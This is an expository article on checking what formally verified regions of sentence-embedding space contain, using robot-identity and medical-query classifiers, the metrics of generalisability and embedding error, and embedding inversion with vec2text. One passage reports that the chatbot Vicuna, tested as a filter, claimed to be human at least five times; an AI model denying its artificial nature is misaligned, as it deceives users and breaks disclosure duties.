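# Checking what verified regions of embedding space contain, by decoding sampled points and testing held-out paraphrases

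## What a verified region guarantees and what it leaves open

Some chatbots have to recognise the question "Are you a robot?" however a user words it. A 2018 California law forbids bots to mislead people about their artificial identity in commercial transactions or in order to influence a vote. EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when someone asks, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2021) contains more than 2,500 wordings of the question and a similar number of utterances that resemble it without asking it, such as "Do you know about robotics?". The best of the machine-learning classifiers it compares, a version of the language model BERT, correctly labelled 95.5 per cent of the test utterances and 89.5 per cent of 370 new utterances from a second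 survey.

Testing of this kind doesn't show how a network handles untested wordings. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a neural network gives the same answer on every input in an infinite set. For text, that set consists of vectors (lists of numbers), but legal requirements and users' concerns are about sentences. Someone therefore has to find out which sentences, with which meanings, a given set of vectors contains.

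### The proof and the inference it licenses

The system uses an encoder, E, and a classifier, N. E is a large model with frozen weights that maps a sentence to a vector, called its embedding. A common choice is Sentence-BERT, trained to place sentences of similar meaning close together. N is a small network that takes the embedding and outputs a label, here "asks about identity" or "other". The proof covers only N because E is too large for the verifier. Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023) explain this limit in *ANTONIO*, which presents a software library that prepares text classifiers for verification. BERT has around 110 million trainable parameters, while the strongest verifier of the time could handle networks of a few hundred thousand nodes.

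A region, S, is a set of vectors, usually a box drawn around the embeddings of one sentence and some variants of it. The original sentence is the seed sentence. A verifier is a program that takes N, S and a label c and tries to prove that

for every x in S, N(x) = c.

S is a verified region if the verifier proves that the classifier N assigns label c to every point in S. N gives each label a score and picks the highest, so with two labels the verifier must show that the score for c minus the score for the other label is positive everywhere in S. It computes a lower bound on this difference over the whole region, and a positive bound completes the proof. Otherwise, the verifier can split the problem at a hidden unit of N. The unit computes max(0, z), which is linear on either side of z = 0, so the verifier can bound the cases z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 separately.

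An incomplete verifier may fail to prove a formula that is true of a region, while a complete one can in principle decide every case. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) gave three verifiers the same classifier of medical queries and the same boxes. ERAN, which is incomplete, proved 57.36 per cent of the boxes, Marabou 82.24 per cent and α,β-CROWN 88.41 per cent. Verifiability, the share of regions proved, therefore depends partly on the verifier, and a failure to prove a region is weak evidence against it.

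From a successful proof one may infer this about any sentence s:

if E(s) lies in S, then N(E(s)) = c.

If the embedding E(s) of a sentence s lies inside a verified region, the classifier must give s the verified label, because the proof covers every point in the region. This holds even for sentences that nobody has written yet, and anyone can check the condition by running the encoder and comparing E(s) with the region's bounds. The guarantee also rules out one kind of mistake. For example, if a region is verified for "asks about identity", no sentence inside it that asks about identity can get the other label.

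Verification does not establish that c is the right label for s. Inferring that would require assuming that every sentence whose embedding lies in S has the meaning that c stands for. No verifier checks this assumption, because its input contains only the weights of N, the limits of the box and the name of a label, not the meanings of sentences. Verification also establishes nothing about sentences whose embeddings lie outside S.

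When a verified region contains a sentence from the wrong class, the harm depends on the region's label. Casadio and colleagues consider a filter for dangerous queries. If a harmless sentence falls inside a region labelled dangerous, the chatbot refuses a harmless request. If a dangerous sentence falls inside a region labelled safe, the system passes it as provably safe. They therefore verify regions only for the class that the filter must catch, and accept that it will also catch some harmless queries.

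### The embedding gap

The embedding gap is the mismatch between a region of vectors and the sentences it is meant to represent. Casadio and colleagues use the term in two senses.

The encoder maps every sentence to a vector, but most vectors correspond to no sentence. Sentences are finite strings, so there are only countably many of them, while a box contains uncountably many points. Whatever the encoder, the sentence vectors therefore occupy zero volume in the box. Verification developed in computer vision, where the problem is milder because every point in the input space is an image, though a distorted one may show nothing a person would recognise.

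In an early attempt, *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022) drew small cubes around the embeddings of single sentences about robot identity. The largest cubes they could verify extended 0.00001 from the centre in each coordinate, while the closest sentences in the data were about 0.05 apart, 5,000 times as far. Such a cube very probably contains only one sentence, so running the classifier once on that sentence would have shown as much as the proof.

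Volume can also make a region seem to contain fewer sentences than it does. *NLP Verification* draws 3,400 boxes around word-level variants of identity questions. The boxes take up about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the space that the whole dataset spans, but they contain 47.67 per cent of a large set of machine-generated variants. Embeddings evidently cluster in a few small areas, so how empty a region is overall doesn't show how many sentences it contains.

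In the linguistic sense, the gap is that sentences with different meanings can lie close together. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with the seed "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?". They asked Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, to rephrase it, and one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which still mentions conversation but drops the question about identity. They then suppose that the embedding of this sentence falls in the verified region around the seed. N would provably label it a question about identity, and the label would be wrong.

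A rewording can plausibly lie inside the verified box. Any variant used to draw the box is inside it by construction, however good the encoder is, and a poor encoder can also place other rewordings there.

### Six sentences on a plane

A small example helps name the ways a region can go wrong. Suppose an encoder returns only two numbers, and a box covers the range of values found among a seed sentence and two misspelled variants, from 1.8 to 2.6 in the first coordinate and from 2.4 to 3.4 in the second. N assigns the label "identity" whenever the two coordinates add up to more than 4. The sentences come from the published work on this task, but the coordinates are made up.

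| Sentence | Embedding | Asks about identity? | In the box? | Label from N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are you a robot? (seed) | (2.0, 3.0) | yes | yes | identity |
| Are you a robt? (variant) | (2.6, 3.4) | yes | yes | identity |
| Are you a ronot? (variant) | (1.8, 2.4) | yes | yes | identity |
| Are you a doctor? | (2.5, 2.5) | no | yes | identity |
| Am I talking to a real person or just a chatbot? | (3.4, 3.1) | yes | no | identity |
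| Do you know about robotics? | (3.0, 0.8) | no | no | other |

One can verify this box by hand. The sum of the coordinates is smallest at the lower left corner, where it is 1.8 + 2.4 = 4.2. That exceeds 4, so N assigns "identity" to every point of the box.

"Are you a doctor?" is a false inclusion, a sentence whose embedding lies in the region although its meaning does not belong there. The proof guarantees that N will misclassify this sentence unless someone changes the encoder, the classifier or the sentence.

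A false exclusion is a sentence with the intended meaning whose embedding lies outside the region, such as "Am I talking to a real person or just a chatbot?" N happens to label this sentence correctly, but no proof guarantees the label. False exclusion therefore reduces coverage but need not be a classifier error. If a deployed filter consults both the verified regions and N, as Casadio and colleagues suggest, N still classifies such a sentence with its ordinary accuracy.

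The centre of the box, (2.2, 2.9), is an unoccupied point, meaning a point in the region to which no known sentence embeds. The proof covers it too. Someone may still find a sentence that embeds there, and it may be of the right kind or the wrong kind.

Whether a sentence counts as a false inclusion also depends on how utterances are labeled. Gros and colleagues needed a rubric of more than 35 categories of utterance. They label "are you a nice person?" as a question about identity but "are you a nice robot?" as ambiguous, because the user may already know they are talking to a robot and be asking about niceness. *NLP Verification* puts the ambiguous utterances in the positive class, on the principle that it is better to be safe than sorry. The same region, with the same encoder and proof, can therefore contain a false inclusion if ambiguous utterances are kept separate and none if they count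 as positive.

### How a box comes about

In the published pipeline the box follows from a short recipe. Take a seed sentence and make variants of it by rule or with a language model. For "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" the word-level rules delete a word, repeat one, swap the order of neighbours, change the tense, make the verb disagree with its subject, and add a negation. Embed the seed and its six variants, and write the seven vectors as the rows of a table with one column per coordinate. The box consists of all vectors whose value in each coordinate j lies between the minimum aⱼ and the maximum bⱼ of column j:

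S = { x : aⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ bⱼ for every j }.

Deciding whether a new sentence lies in S takes two comparisons per coordinate.

The convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the seven points, would be a tighter shape, but computing it takes too many steps. The number of steps grows as the number of points raised to half the number of dimensions, which is roughly 10⁶³⁰ for the 1,904 training sentences and 384 dimensions of the 2022 study. Zonotopes, shapes built from line segments, are practical to compute and more precise than boxes, but the complete verifiers do not support them in practice, while every verifier accepts boxes.

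A box takes in much more space than the convex hull of the points that define it. In the invented example, the three points form a triangle of area 0.14, and the box has an area of 0.80. The difference is far greater in higher dimensions. Seven points span at most six dimensions, so in 30 dimensions their hull has no volume, and almost every point of a box around them lies outside it. Most of the unoccupied points in a region result from this choice of shape.

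Rotating the data recovers some of the loss. If the points lie along a diagonal, an upright box around them is mostly empty space in its corners, so Casadio and colleagues first turn the data until its main directions of spread line up with the axes. They write the table of embeddings as a matrix X and compute its singular value decomposition, X = UΣVᵀ, in which the columns of V are the directions along which the data varies most. XV is the rotated data, and its minimum and maximum in each coordinate give a tighter box. For the three points in the example, this cuts the area from 0.80 to about 0.32. "Are you a doctor?" now falls outside the box, and N still assigns "identity" to every point inside it.

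Real data gives a less tidy result. The 2022 study drew one box around all the training sentences that clearly ask about identity and counted which test sentences fell inside:

| Test sentences inside the box | Upright box | Rotated box |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about identity | 74.26% | 54.90% |
| Ambiguous | 28.43% | 1.96% |
| Do not ask about identity | 7.25% | 0.78% |

Rotating the box removed nearly nine in ten of the false inclusions but raised false exclusions from about a quarter of the right sentences to 45 per cent. A tighter box discards both right and wrong sentences, and its geometry gives no way to distinguish them. Moving the sides of the box inwards until known wrong sentences drop out has the same problem, as does splitting a class into clusters with a box around each. Both of these remedies work only against wrong sentences that are already known.

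The last step before verification is to reduce the number of dimensions in the embeddings. The version of Sentence-BERT that ANTONIO uses returns 384 numbers, but the classifier in *NLP Verification* takes only 30. ANTONIO therefore applies principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions in which the data varies most. Casadio and colleagues do this because it tightens the verifier's bounds and speeds up both training and verification. The 2022 study used the full embeddings and failed to verify a single box in 35 set-ups. This is not a direct comparison, because each of those boxes enclosed a whole class or a large cluster of it, rather than one seed with its variants.

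Reducing the embedding's dimension changes what the proof guarantees. If P is the rotation and reduction together, the proof guarantees that N(P(E(s))) = c whenever P(E(s)) lies in S. Two sentences whose embeddings differ only in the discarded directions map to the same point, so N gives them the same output and the guarantee covers both or neither. In the original 384 dimensions, a verified box is bounded in 30 directions and unbounded in the other 354. The encoder may represent some differences in meaning in those 354 directions, in which case a box can contain sentences whose embeddings differ in meaningful ways. A point of S also no longer corresponds to a single embedding, which makes it harder to decode with an inversion model, a model that produces text to match a given vector.

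This pipeline is still in use. Casadio and three of his co-authors used it to build safeNLP, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, from the robot-identity questions and a set of medical queries. A verifier that does well on safeNLP has proved many formulas of the kind given above, but the further premise about meaning still has to be checked by other means.

Researchers hold three views on what evidence would connect a verified region to the text it is meant to cover. The first is that an auditor should embed sentences whose meaning is known and count how many fall inside the regions, as Casadio and colleagues do with their measures of generalisability and embedding error. The second is that known sentences cover too little of a region, so the auditor should sample points from the region itself, decode them into text and read the results. The third is that a guarantee should apply to an explicit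 list of sentences or a stated probability distribution over texts, rather than to a continuous region.

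## The case for testing regions with known sentences

In use, a classifier receives only vectors that the encoder computed from sentences. Points that no sentence maps to never affect a user, however much of a region they fill. An auditor therefore has good reason to test whether known sentences fall inside a region. Casadio and colleagues made this test part of their verification pipeline and want every paper on verified text classifiers to report its results.

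If a known sentence's embedding falls inside a region, the result is hard to dispute because anyone with the encoder and the region's bounds can check it. They could, for example, confirm that a harmless sentence lies inside a region verified as dangerous.

The test also takes little computation. Checking whether a sentence falls in a 30-dimensional box takes at most 60 comparisons, so checking it against 3,400 boxes takes at most 204,000. For 144,500 sentences, the size of the paper's largest test, the total is about 30 billion comparisons, or some minutes on an ordinary computer. An auditor can repeat the test on new sentences without rerunning the verifier.

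### One count for right sentences and one for wrong ones

Let S₁, …, S_l be the regions and V a finite set of test embeddings. Generalisability is the share of V that falls inside at least one region:

G(V, S₁, …, S_l) = |V ∩ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ S_l)| / |V|.

For this count, V contains embeddings of sentences that belong to the regions' class, so a high value is good. Embedding error is the share of regions that contain at least one member of V:

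F(V, S₁, …, S_l) = (1/l) · Σᵢ 1[V ∩ Sᵢ ≠ ∅].

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Here V contains embeddings of sentences from the other class, so a low value is good.

Both counts are easy to work by hand on the invented plane of the six sentences, where N assigns "identity" whenever the two coordinates add up to more than 4. Box A is the one already described, from 1.8 to 2.6 in the first coordinate and from 2.4 to 3.4 in the second. Box B runs from 2.4 to 3.2 and from 3.0 to 3.8, and box C from 3.6 to 4.4 and from 1.0 to 1.8. The coordinates of their lower left corners add up to 4.2, 5.4 and 4.6, so N provably assigns "identity" throughout all three, and verifiability is 100 per cent. Nine test sentences embed as follows:

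| Test embedding | Asks about identity? | Boxes that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| (2.0, 2.8) | yes | A |
| (2.5, 3.2) | yes | A and B |
| (3.0, 3.6) | yes | B |
| (3.4, 3.1) | yes | none |
| (1.2, 3.0) | yes | none |
| (2.5, 2.5) | no | A |
| (2.2, 2.6) | no | A |
| (3.0, 0.8) | no | none |
| (1.0, 1.0) | no | none |

Three of the five identity questions lie in at least one box, so generalisability is 60 per cent. The point (2.5, 3.2) lies in two boxes but counts once, because the formula uses the union. Only one of the three boxes, A, contains wrong sentences, so embedding error is 33 per cent.

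Embedding error counts box A once whether it holds two wrong sentences or two hundred, so it is not a rate over sentences. Casadio and colleagues therefore also report false positives, the share of wrong-class test embeddings that lie in at least one region, which is 50 per cent (two in four) in the example. Embedding error also depends on how many regions the auditor counts. Box C contains no test sentences, but removing it would raise embedding error to one in two, even though the same wrong sentences would still lie in a region.

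### The data and the generated variants

Casadio and colleagues ran the test on two datasets. From R-U-A-Robot they took 6,800 utterances: 2,720 that ask about identity, 680 ambiguous ones that they added to the positive class, and 3,400 that do not ask. The other dataset contains 2,917 queries, 1,417 medical and 1,500 non-medical, which its makers collected from Reddit forums such as r/AskDocs. Some of the medical queries have risk grades, which Casadio and colleagues merged because few queries fell into the most serious ones. They kept only the medical queries that medical practitioners had labelled as medical.

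The identity questions are many wordings of one question, while the medical queries ask about many different things. In both datasets, the negative class consists of everything else and has no meaning of its own, so the regions surround only positive sentences, 3,400 for robot identity and 989 for medicine.

Each experiment needs many more sentences than the datasets contain, so the researchers generated variants. Five rules imitate typing errors by inserting, deleting, replacing, swapping or repeating a character. Six more edit whole words in the ways already described. For medical queries the researchers left out negation, because turning "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee" can change the label. They also used Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 trained to rewrite sentences, and the chatbot Vicuna, which they instructed to rephrase each sentence five times.

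The baseline classifier is a small network with 30 inputs, a layer of 128 units and two outputs. It correctly labelled 93.57 per cent of the test sentences on robot identity and 94.49 per cent of the medical ones.

### Small regions are easy to prove and almost empty

One experiment compares three kinds of region. The simplest is a cube centred on the embedding of a single sentence, with a half-width of either 0.005 or 0.05. The second is a box around variants generated by the word-level rules for identity questions and by Polyjuice for medical queries. The third is a single box around the whole positive class, shrunk until it contains no known negative sentence.

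The test variants came from the same generators. Applying all eleven rules to the identity questions, four times each at random places, gave 144,500 variants. The medical queries had 11,209 variants. A dash in the table marks a figure the paper does not report.

| Regions | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou | Test variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot identity** | | | |
| Cubes, half-width 0.005 | 88.67% | – | 2,821 (1.95%) |
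| Cubes, half-width 0.05 | 0.00% | 1.79% | 55,592 (38.47%) |
| Boxes around word-level variants | 1.80% | 11.69% | 68,882 (47.67%) |
| One shrunken box for the class | 0.00% | – | 73,561 (50.91%) |
| **Medical queries** | | | |
| Cubes, half-width 0.005 | 97.86% | – | 10 (0.09%) |
| Cubes, half-width 0.05 | 5.00% | 37.96% | 3,194 (28.49%) |
| Boxes around Polyjuice variants | 50.09% | 61.57% | 3,222 (28.74%) |
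| One shrunken box for the class | 0.00% | – | 4,162 (37.13%) |

The smallest cubes show most clearly why the test is needed. They do best on verifiability, with ERAN proving nearly nine in ten on robot identity and almost all of the medical ones, but they contain very few known sentences. The 3,400 robot identity cubes contain only 2,821 variants in total, fewer than one each on average, and the 989 medical cubes contain ten. Casadio and colleagues call such results "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". Counting the known sentences in each cube reveals this problem, which a verifier cannot detect.

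Making the cubes ten times as wide multiplies their volume by 10³⁰ in 30 dimensions. The wider cubes contain over a third of the variants, but ERAN verifies none of these cubes on robot identity. The paper calls this the trade-off between verifiability and generalisability. A larger region contains more sentences, but it is also more likely to include points that N gives the other label.

Boxes around variants reduce the trade-off. On robot identity, their average volume is 1.28 × 10⁻³⁰, close to the 10⁻³⁰ of the wider cubes, yet they contain 13,290 more variants and Marabou proves more than six times as many boxes as cubes. Size alone cannot explain this, so the shape must help. The medical result is weaker evidence that shape helps, because the Polyjuice boxes have about 200 times the volume of the wider cubes and contain only 28 more variants, although Marabou proves a larger share of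 the boxes.

The 47.67 per cent counts variants inside all the boxes, whether or not a verifier proved them. The single large box, for example, has the highest capture rate in each dataset but was not proved. Marabou proved only 11.69 per cent of the word-level boxes with the baseline network, so the share of variants with a guarantee may have been far below half. Six of the eleven rules that produced the test variants also produced the boxes, so the test shows that the boxes contain other edits of the same kind, but not that they contain new ways of asking.

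Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues had already presented the same three counts for robot identity in a July 2023 talk, *One Picture Paints a Thousand Words*. The later paper repeats that measurement, so it is not an independent replication.

Training N differently can raise the share of boxes that a verifier proves, even when the boxes stay the same. Casadio and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which searches each box for the point that N labels worst. The search starts at a point in the box, steps in the direction that increases N's error, and moves back to the nearest point of the box if a step leaves it. They scaled the step separately in each coordinate, because a box can be wide in one and narrow in another. They then trained N on the points this search found.

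After this training on the word-level boxes, Marabou proved 45.12 per cent of them, up from 11.69 per cent. Accuracy on the test sentences fell by about one percentage point, to 92.37 per cent. Adding the word-level variants to the training data as ordinary examples did not help, and Marabou then proved 11.30 per cent of the boxes. Generalisability stays the same in both cases, because the number of variants in a fixed set of boxes does not depend on N.

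### How a proved region can contain wrong sentences

Embedding error matters because a proof does not rule it out. Casadio and colleagues describe it as seemingly paradoxical that a verifier can prove a region while a test shows that the region contains sentences of the wrong class. Both results can hold because the proof concerns only the label that N gives, while the test compares that label with the class people give the sentence.

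Such cases have been traced to two assumptions that earlier work on verifying text classifiers mostly left unexamined. One is that the encoder places sentences of similar meaning close together and sentences of different meaning far apart. The other is that generated variants keep the meaning of the original. Embedding error measures the combined effect of failures in both assumptions and can't separate the two causes.

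A verified region can contain a wrong-class sentence only if N mislabels that sentence. If N correctly labels it "other", no sound verifier can prove that every point in the region has the label "identity", so verification fails. Casadio and colleagues mention this effect as a nuisance, because a few leftover variants of an unwanted sentence can make a large region impossible to verify. The effect benefits an auditor, however, and is one reason to expect few wrong sentences in verified regions.

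### Embedding error by encoder

To measure embedding error, Casadio and colleagues drew each box around a sentence and up to sixteen variants of it: five with typing errors, six with word-level edits and five rewordings by Vicuna. They then generated variants of the negative sentences in the same way and counted how many fell inside boxes that Marabou had verified.

Casadio and colleagues compared three encoders. The smallest is the version of Sentence-BERT with 384-number embeddings, which has 22 million parameters. The other two are S-GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. The researchers trained two networks for Sentence-BERT, one using boxes drawn around all variants and the other using boxes drawn only around variants whose cosine similarity to the original, a measure of the angle between the two embeddings, exceeds 0.6. The table calls these "all variants" and "filtered variants".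 In the journal version, they say they scored the untrained baseline on filtered boxes. The paper lists one trained network for each S-GPT encoder.

The results for robot identity, with 3,400 boxes, 44,013 variants of identity questions and 40,270 variants of other sentences, were:

| Encoder and network | Boxes verified | Identity variants inside | Boxes with a wrong sentence | Wrong variants inside |
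|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT 22M, baseline | 2.56% | 1,256 (2.85%) | 1 (0.03%) | 27 (0.07%) |
| Sentence-BERT 22M, trained, all variants | 15.92% | 8,361 (19.00%) | 1 (0.03%) | 72 (0.18%) |
| Sentence-BERT 22M, trained, filtered variants | 21.89% | 9,530 (21.65%) | 3 (0.09%) | 101 (0.25%) |
| S-GPT 1.3B, baseline | 0.34% | 128 (0.29%) | 0 | 0 |
| S-GPT 1.3B, trained | 11.27% | 5,633 (12.80%) | 2 (0.06%) | 27 (0.07%) |
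| S-GPT 2.7B, baseline | 0.35% | 183 (0.42%) | 0 | 0 |
| S-GPT 2.7B, trained | 11.63% | 5,950 (13.52%) | 1 (0.03%) | 18 (0.04%) |

For medical queries there were 989 boxes and 15,530 variants of medical queries. None of the 12,709 variants of other sentences fell inside a verified box with any encoder or network, so embedding error and false positives were zero throughout:

| Encoder and network | Boxes verified | Medical variants inside |
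|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT 22M, baseline | 58.71% | 9,135 (58.82%) |
| Sentence-BERT 22M, trained, all variants | 70.61% | 10,879 (70.05%) |
| Sentence-BERT 22M, trained, filtered variants | 73.47% | 10,964 (70.60%) |
| S-GPT 1.3B, baseline | 11.02% | 2,092 (13.47%) |
| S-GPT 1.3B, trained | 20.19% | 3,133 (20.17%) |
| S-GPT 2.7B, baseline | 13.44% | 2,489 (16.03%) |
| S-GPT 2.7B, trained | 24.92% | 3,957 (25.48%) |

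Casadio and colleagues conclude that embedding errors occur, since five of the fourteen rows have them, but that they are less severe than one might fear. At worst, three boxes in 3,400 contain a wrong sentence, and one can in principle delete those boxes. The strongest evidence for verified regions as a practical tool is that more than 40,000 attempts to place a wrong sentence inside them succeeded at most 101 times.

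The percentages understate the error rate, however, because errors are counted only in the verified boxes but divided by all 3,400. The table implies this, since the baseline and the network trained on filtered variants face the same boxes but have different error counts, which can only happen if the count depends on what Marabou proved. With filtered variants, Marabou verified about 744 boxes, and three of them (0.4 per cent) contain a wrong sentence. For the baseline, it verified about 87, and one (just over 1 per cent) contains a wrong sentence. These rates are still low, but they are based on one to three boxes with errors each, too few to rank the encoders or to decide whether filtering helps.

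One box can also hold many wrong sentences. For Sentence-BERT trained on all variants, the only faulty box contains all 72 wrong variants that got through.

The choice of negative test sentences makes the test easier to pass. They were generated from sentences in N's training data, whose labels N had already learned. Any wrong sentence inside a verified box is one that N mislabels, so these negatives should turn up fewer errors than new sentences would. N does make many mistakes on new sentences. On a separate test set with generated variants, the Sentence-BERT network trained on all variants was right about only 81.25 per cent of the sentences it labelled "identity". The paper doesn't report how many of the rest fell inside verified boxes.

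Generalisability has a similar weakness in these tables. The 15,530 medical variants appear to be the same ones used to draw the boxes, since the counts match. If so, each verified box drawn around all of a seed sentence's variants contains those variants by construction, and generalisability should be about as high as verifiability even if the boxes contain nothing new. Marabou verified 70.61 per cent of these boxes, and the verified boxes contained 70.05 per cent of the variants. There is some sign of wider coverage on robot identity. Verifying 15.92 per cent of the boxes should account for about 7,000 variants, but the verified boxes contained 8,361, so roughly 1,350 variants, about 3 per cent of the total, probably came from other seed sentences.

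Some of the errors on robot identity may be labelling mistakes. Casadio and colleagues list wrong variants that fell inside boxes of the network trained on filtered variants. Two of them, "You a chump" and "You a liar", differ from "You a robot" by one word. Another is "if a computer can feel, does that make it a machine or a person". Vicuna made it from a sentence that asks whether feeling emotions makes the listener "a computer or an actual human", which arguably is a question about identity. The negative training data also includes the scrambled "are robot you you a", which its makers labelled negative for being ungrammatical. The word-swapping rule can produce almost the same string from an identity question.

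### Why the authors accept false alarms

Casadio and colleagues see the verified classifier as a filter in front of a larger system such as a chatbot. When the filter flags a message, a simple rule-based program replies instead, disclosing that it is a machine or declining to give medical advice. They compare the two kinds of error to misread road signs. For a self-driving car, mistaking a 20 mph sign for a 60 mph sign is more dangerous than the reverse. Similarly, a chatbot that needlessly refuses a question annoys its user, but one that denies being a machine may break the law.

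They therefore verify only regions of the class that the filter must catch. The only mistake possible inside such a region is a false alarm, and embedding error counts the regions where the test has found a false alarm.

How much this costs depends on the classifier as a whole, including its behaviour outside the regions, and two standard measures describe it. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that belong to the class, or true positives divided by true positives plus false positives. Recall is the share of sentences of the class that the filter flags, or true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives. (A footnote in both versions of the paper prints the two definitions the wrong way round, though the discussion of the results follows the usual ones.)

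On the robot identity dataset with Sentence-BERT, training on the boxes raised recall from 91.29 to 98.63 per cent and lowered precision from 95.68 to 84.97 per cent. The filter missed about 1.4 per cent of identity questions, down from 8.7 per cent. If the test set is evenly split between the classes, as the full dataset is, the filter also flagged about 17 per cent of other sentences, up from about 4 per cent. On generated variants of the test sentences, recall rose more, from 71.86 to 94.66 per cent.

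For a legal duty to disclose, that is probably a good trade-off. It is harder to defend with the larger encoders. The network trained on S-GPT 2.7B found 99.80 per cent of the identity questions, but its precision was 60.18 per cent, so on an evenly split test set it flagged about two in three unrelated sentences. Its embedding error was only 0.03 per cent. A low embedding error in the verified regions doesn't show that the filter is usable, because N also flags unrelated sentences outside them.

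The paper also tests Vicuna in place of a dedicated classifier, with an instruction to give a fixed reply whenever a user asked about its identity. Vicuna reached a precision of 51.67 per cent and a recall of 58.35 per cent, and it claimed to be human at least five times. About 40 per cent of its answers were empty because of technical errors and were excluded. Vicuna was a small open model from 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence of what current models could do as filters.

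### Limits the authors concede

Generalisability, which Casadio and colleagues call a heuristic, estimates how many new sentences of similar meaning a region contains, assuming that the generated variants are valid sentences of the right class. Vicuna's variants often violated this assumption. It turned "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!" and rephrased "Where did my period go??" as "I seem to have misplaced my period." For identity questions, two people who checked a sample judged that between a fifth and a quarter of its rewordings no longer had the right label. Finding many such sentences in a region is not evidence that the region covers what users will write.

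They also concede that part of the robot-identity task has no settled answer. Whether a chatbot must disclose that it is a chatbot when a user asks about its favourite food depends on how far the duty to disclose extends. The line between questions that require disclosure and those that don't also becomes harder to draw as chatbots sound more human. An embedding error near that line may therefore reflect unsettled labels more than a fault in the region.

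The best network's verified regions contain 21.65 per cent of the identity variants, and the rest have no guarantee. Casadio and colleagues still consider this a robust filter, because the dataset consists largely of difficult rewordings of one question. For medicine, coverage is 70.6 per cent, but they note that many medical queries appear neither in the dataset nor in the regions. They propose a new dataset limited to queries about serious and critical conditions, so that the proofs cover the cases where bad advice would do most harm.

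They also do not claim that the low embedding error will carry over to other uses. They expect it to vary from one setting to another, so they ask others to report it. They expect that no encoder will remove the problem, because no program can compute in general whether two sentences mean the same thing.

Their test can find a wrong sentence only if a person has thought of it or a program has generated it. They have no method for checking the rest of a region, because an encoder has no inverse to turn points back into sentences. They write that this makes it hard for people to understand what sort of sentences a region captures.

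## How an embedding is turned back into text

An encoder has no exact inverse, but a program can look for a sentence whose embedding lies close to a given vector. Researchers call this embedding inversion, and most of them study it as a privacy risk, because companies store documents as embeddings in online databases, often assuming that nobody can recover the text. To decode points in a verified region, an auditor would use the tools that researchers built to test that assumption.

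### Inversion as a search for text

Most later work builds on vec2text, a method that Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced. They state the task as a search. Given an encoder E and a target vector e, find the text

x̂ = argmax over x of cos(E(x), e).

The cosine similarity, cos, of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction. No program can try every text, because with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) there are about 10¹⁴³ possible texts of 32 tokens.

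Morris and colleagues therefore treat inversion as controlled generation, which means producing text that meets a condition a program can measure, in this case that the text's embedding is close to e. Other methods of controlled generation usually need gradients, which require access to the internals of the model that measures the condition. Vec2text only needs to embed a text and compare the result with e.

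### Guess, embed, correct

Vec2text consists of two models, each with about 235 million parameters. Both start from T5, a language model that takes in one sequence and writes out another. The first model produces a guess from the vector alone. A small network spreads the vector over 16 input positions, and T5 writes a text from them. For one encoder, GTR-base, Morris and colleagues trained this model on 5 million Wikipedia passages, cut to 32 tokens, and their embeddings. Training looks for the parameters θ that make the true passage as probable as possible on average:

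θ = argmax 𝔼[p(x | E(x); θ)], where x runs over the training passages.

The second model, the corrector, rewrites the guess. In round t the program embeds the current guess xₜ and gives the corrector the target e, the embedding E(xₜ), the difference e − E(xₜ) and the words of xₜ. The difference indicates the direction in which the guess is off. The corrector then writes a new text, which becomes the guess for the next round.

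Morris and colleagues ran the first model over the training passages and trained the corrector to produce the true passage from each guess. The corrector learned only single corrections, but applying it repeatedly keeps improving the text.

The invented plane of the six sentences can illustrate two corrections. Suppose the program has only the target vector (2.0, 3.0), which is the made-up embedding of "Are you a robot?"

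| Stage | Text | Embedding | Target minus embedding | Cosine similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | Do you know about robotics? | (3.0, 0.8) | (−1.0, 2.2) | 0.75 |
| After one correction | Are you a doctor? | (2.5, 2.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.98 |
| After two corrections | Are you a robot? | (2.0, 3.0) | (0, 0) | 1.00 |

After one correction the similarity is 0.98, although the sentence asks about something else. Cosine similarity also ignores vector length, so a sentence at (4.0, 6.0) would score 1.00 even though it lies far outside the box around the seed. Many encoders scale every embedding to length 1, which removes this problem for sentences, but a point picked from inside a box generally does not have length 1.

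Morris and colleagues show an example run on a Wikipedia sentence about the German painter Nabo Gass. The first guess had a similarity of 0.85 and gave the wrong birth date and birthplace. The second scored 0.99 but still had the wrong day and town. The third also scored 0.99 and lacked only a comma, and the fourth was exact.

The program can also keep several guesses after each round. If it keeps b guesses, the corrector generates b rewrites of each, and the program embeds all b × b rewrites and keeps the b whose embeddings are closest to the target. Morris and colleagues used up to eight guesses and 50 rounds, which means embedding up to 3,200 texts to decode one vector.

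### How much text comes back

Exact recovery is the share of texts that come back word for word. BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 100, measures how many short runs of words the output shares with the original. Morris and colleagues report both, for GTR-base and for ada-002, a commercial encoder from OpenAI:

| Set-up | BLEU | Exact recovery | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wikipedia, 32 tokens, GTR-base** | | | |
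| First model alone | 31.9 | 0% | 0.91 |
| 1 correction | 50.7 | 0% | 0.96 |
| 20 corrections | 83.9 | 40.2% | 0.99 |
| 50 corrections | 85.4 | 40.6% | 0.99 |
| 50 corrections, several guesses kept | 97.3 | 92.0% | 0.99 |
| **Web passages, 32 tokens, ada-002** | | | |
| First model alone | 26.2 | 0% | 0.94 |
| 50 corrections, several guesses kept | 83.4 | 60.9% | 0.99 |
| **Web passages, 81 tokens on average, ada-002** | | | |
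| First model alone | 17.0 | 0.6% | 0.95 |
| 50 corrections, several guesses kept | 55.0 | 8.0% | 0.99 |

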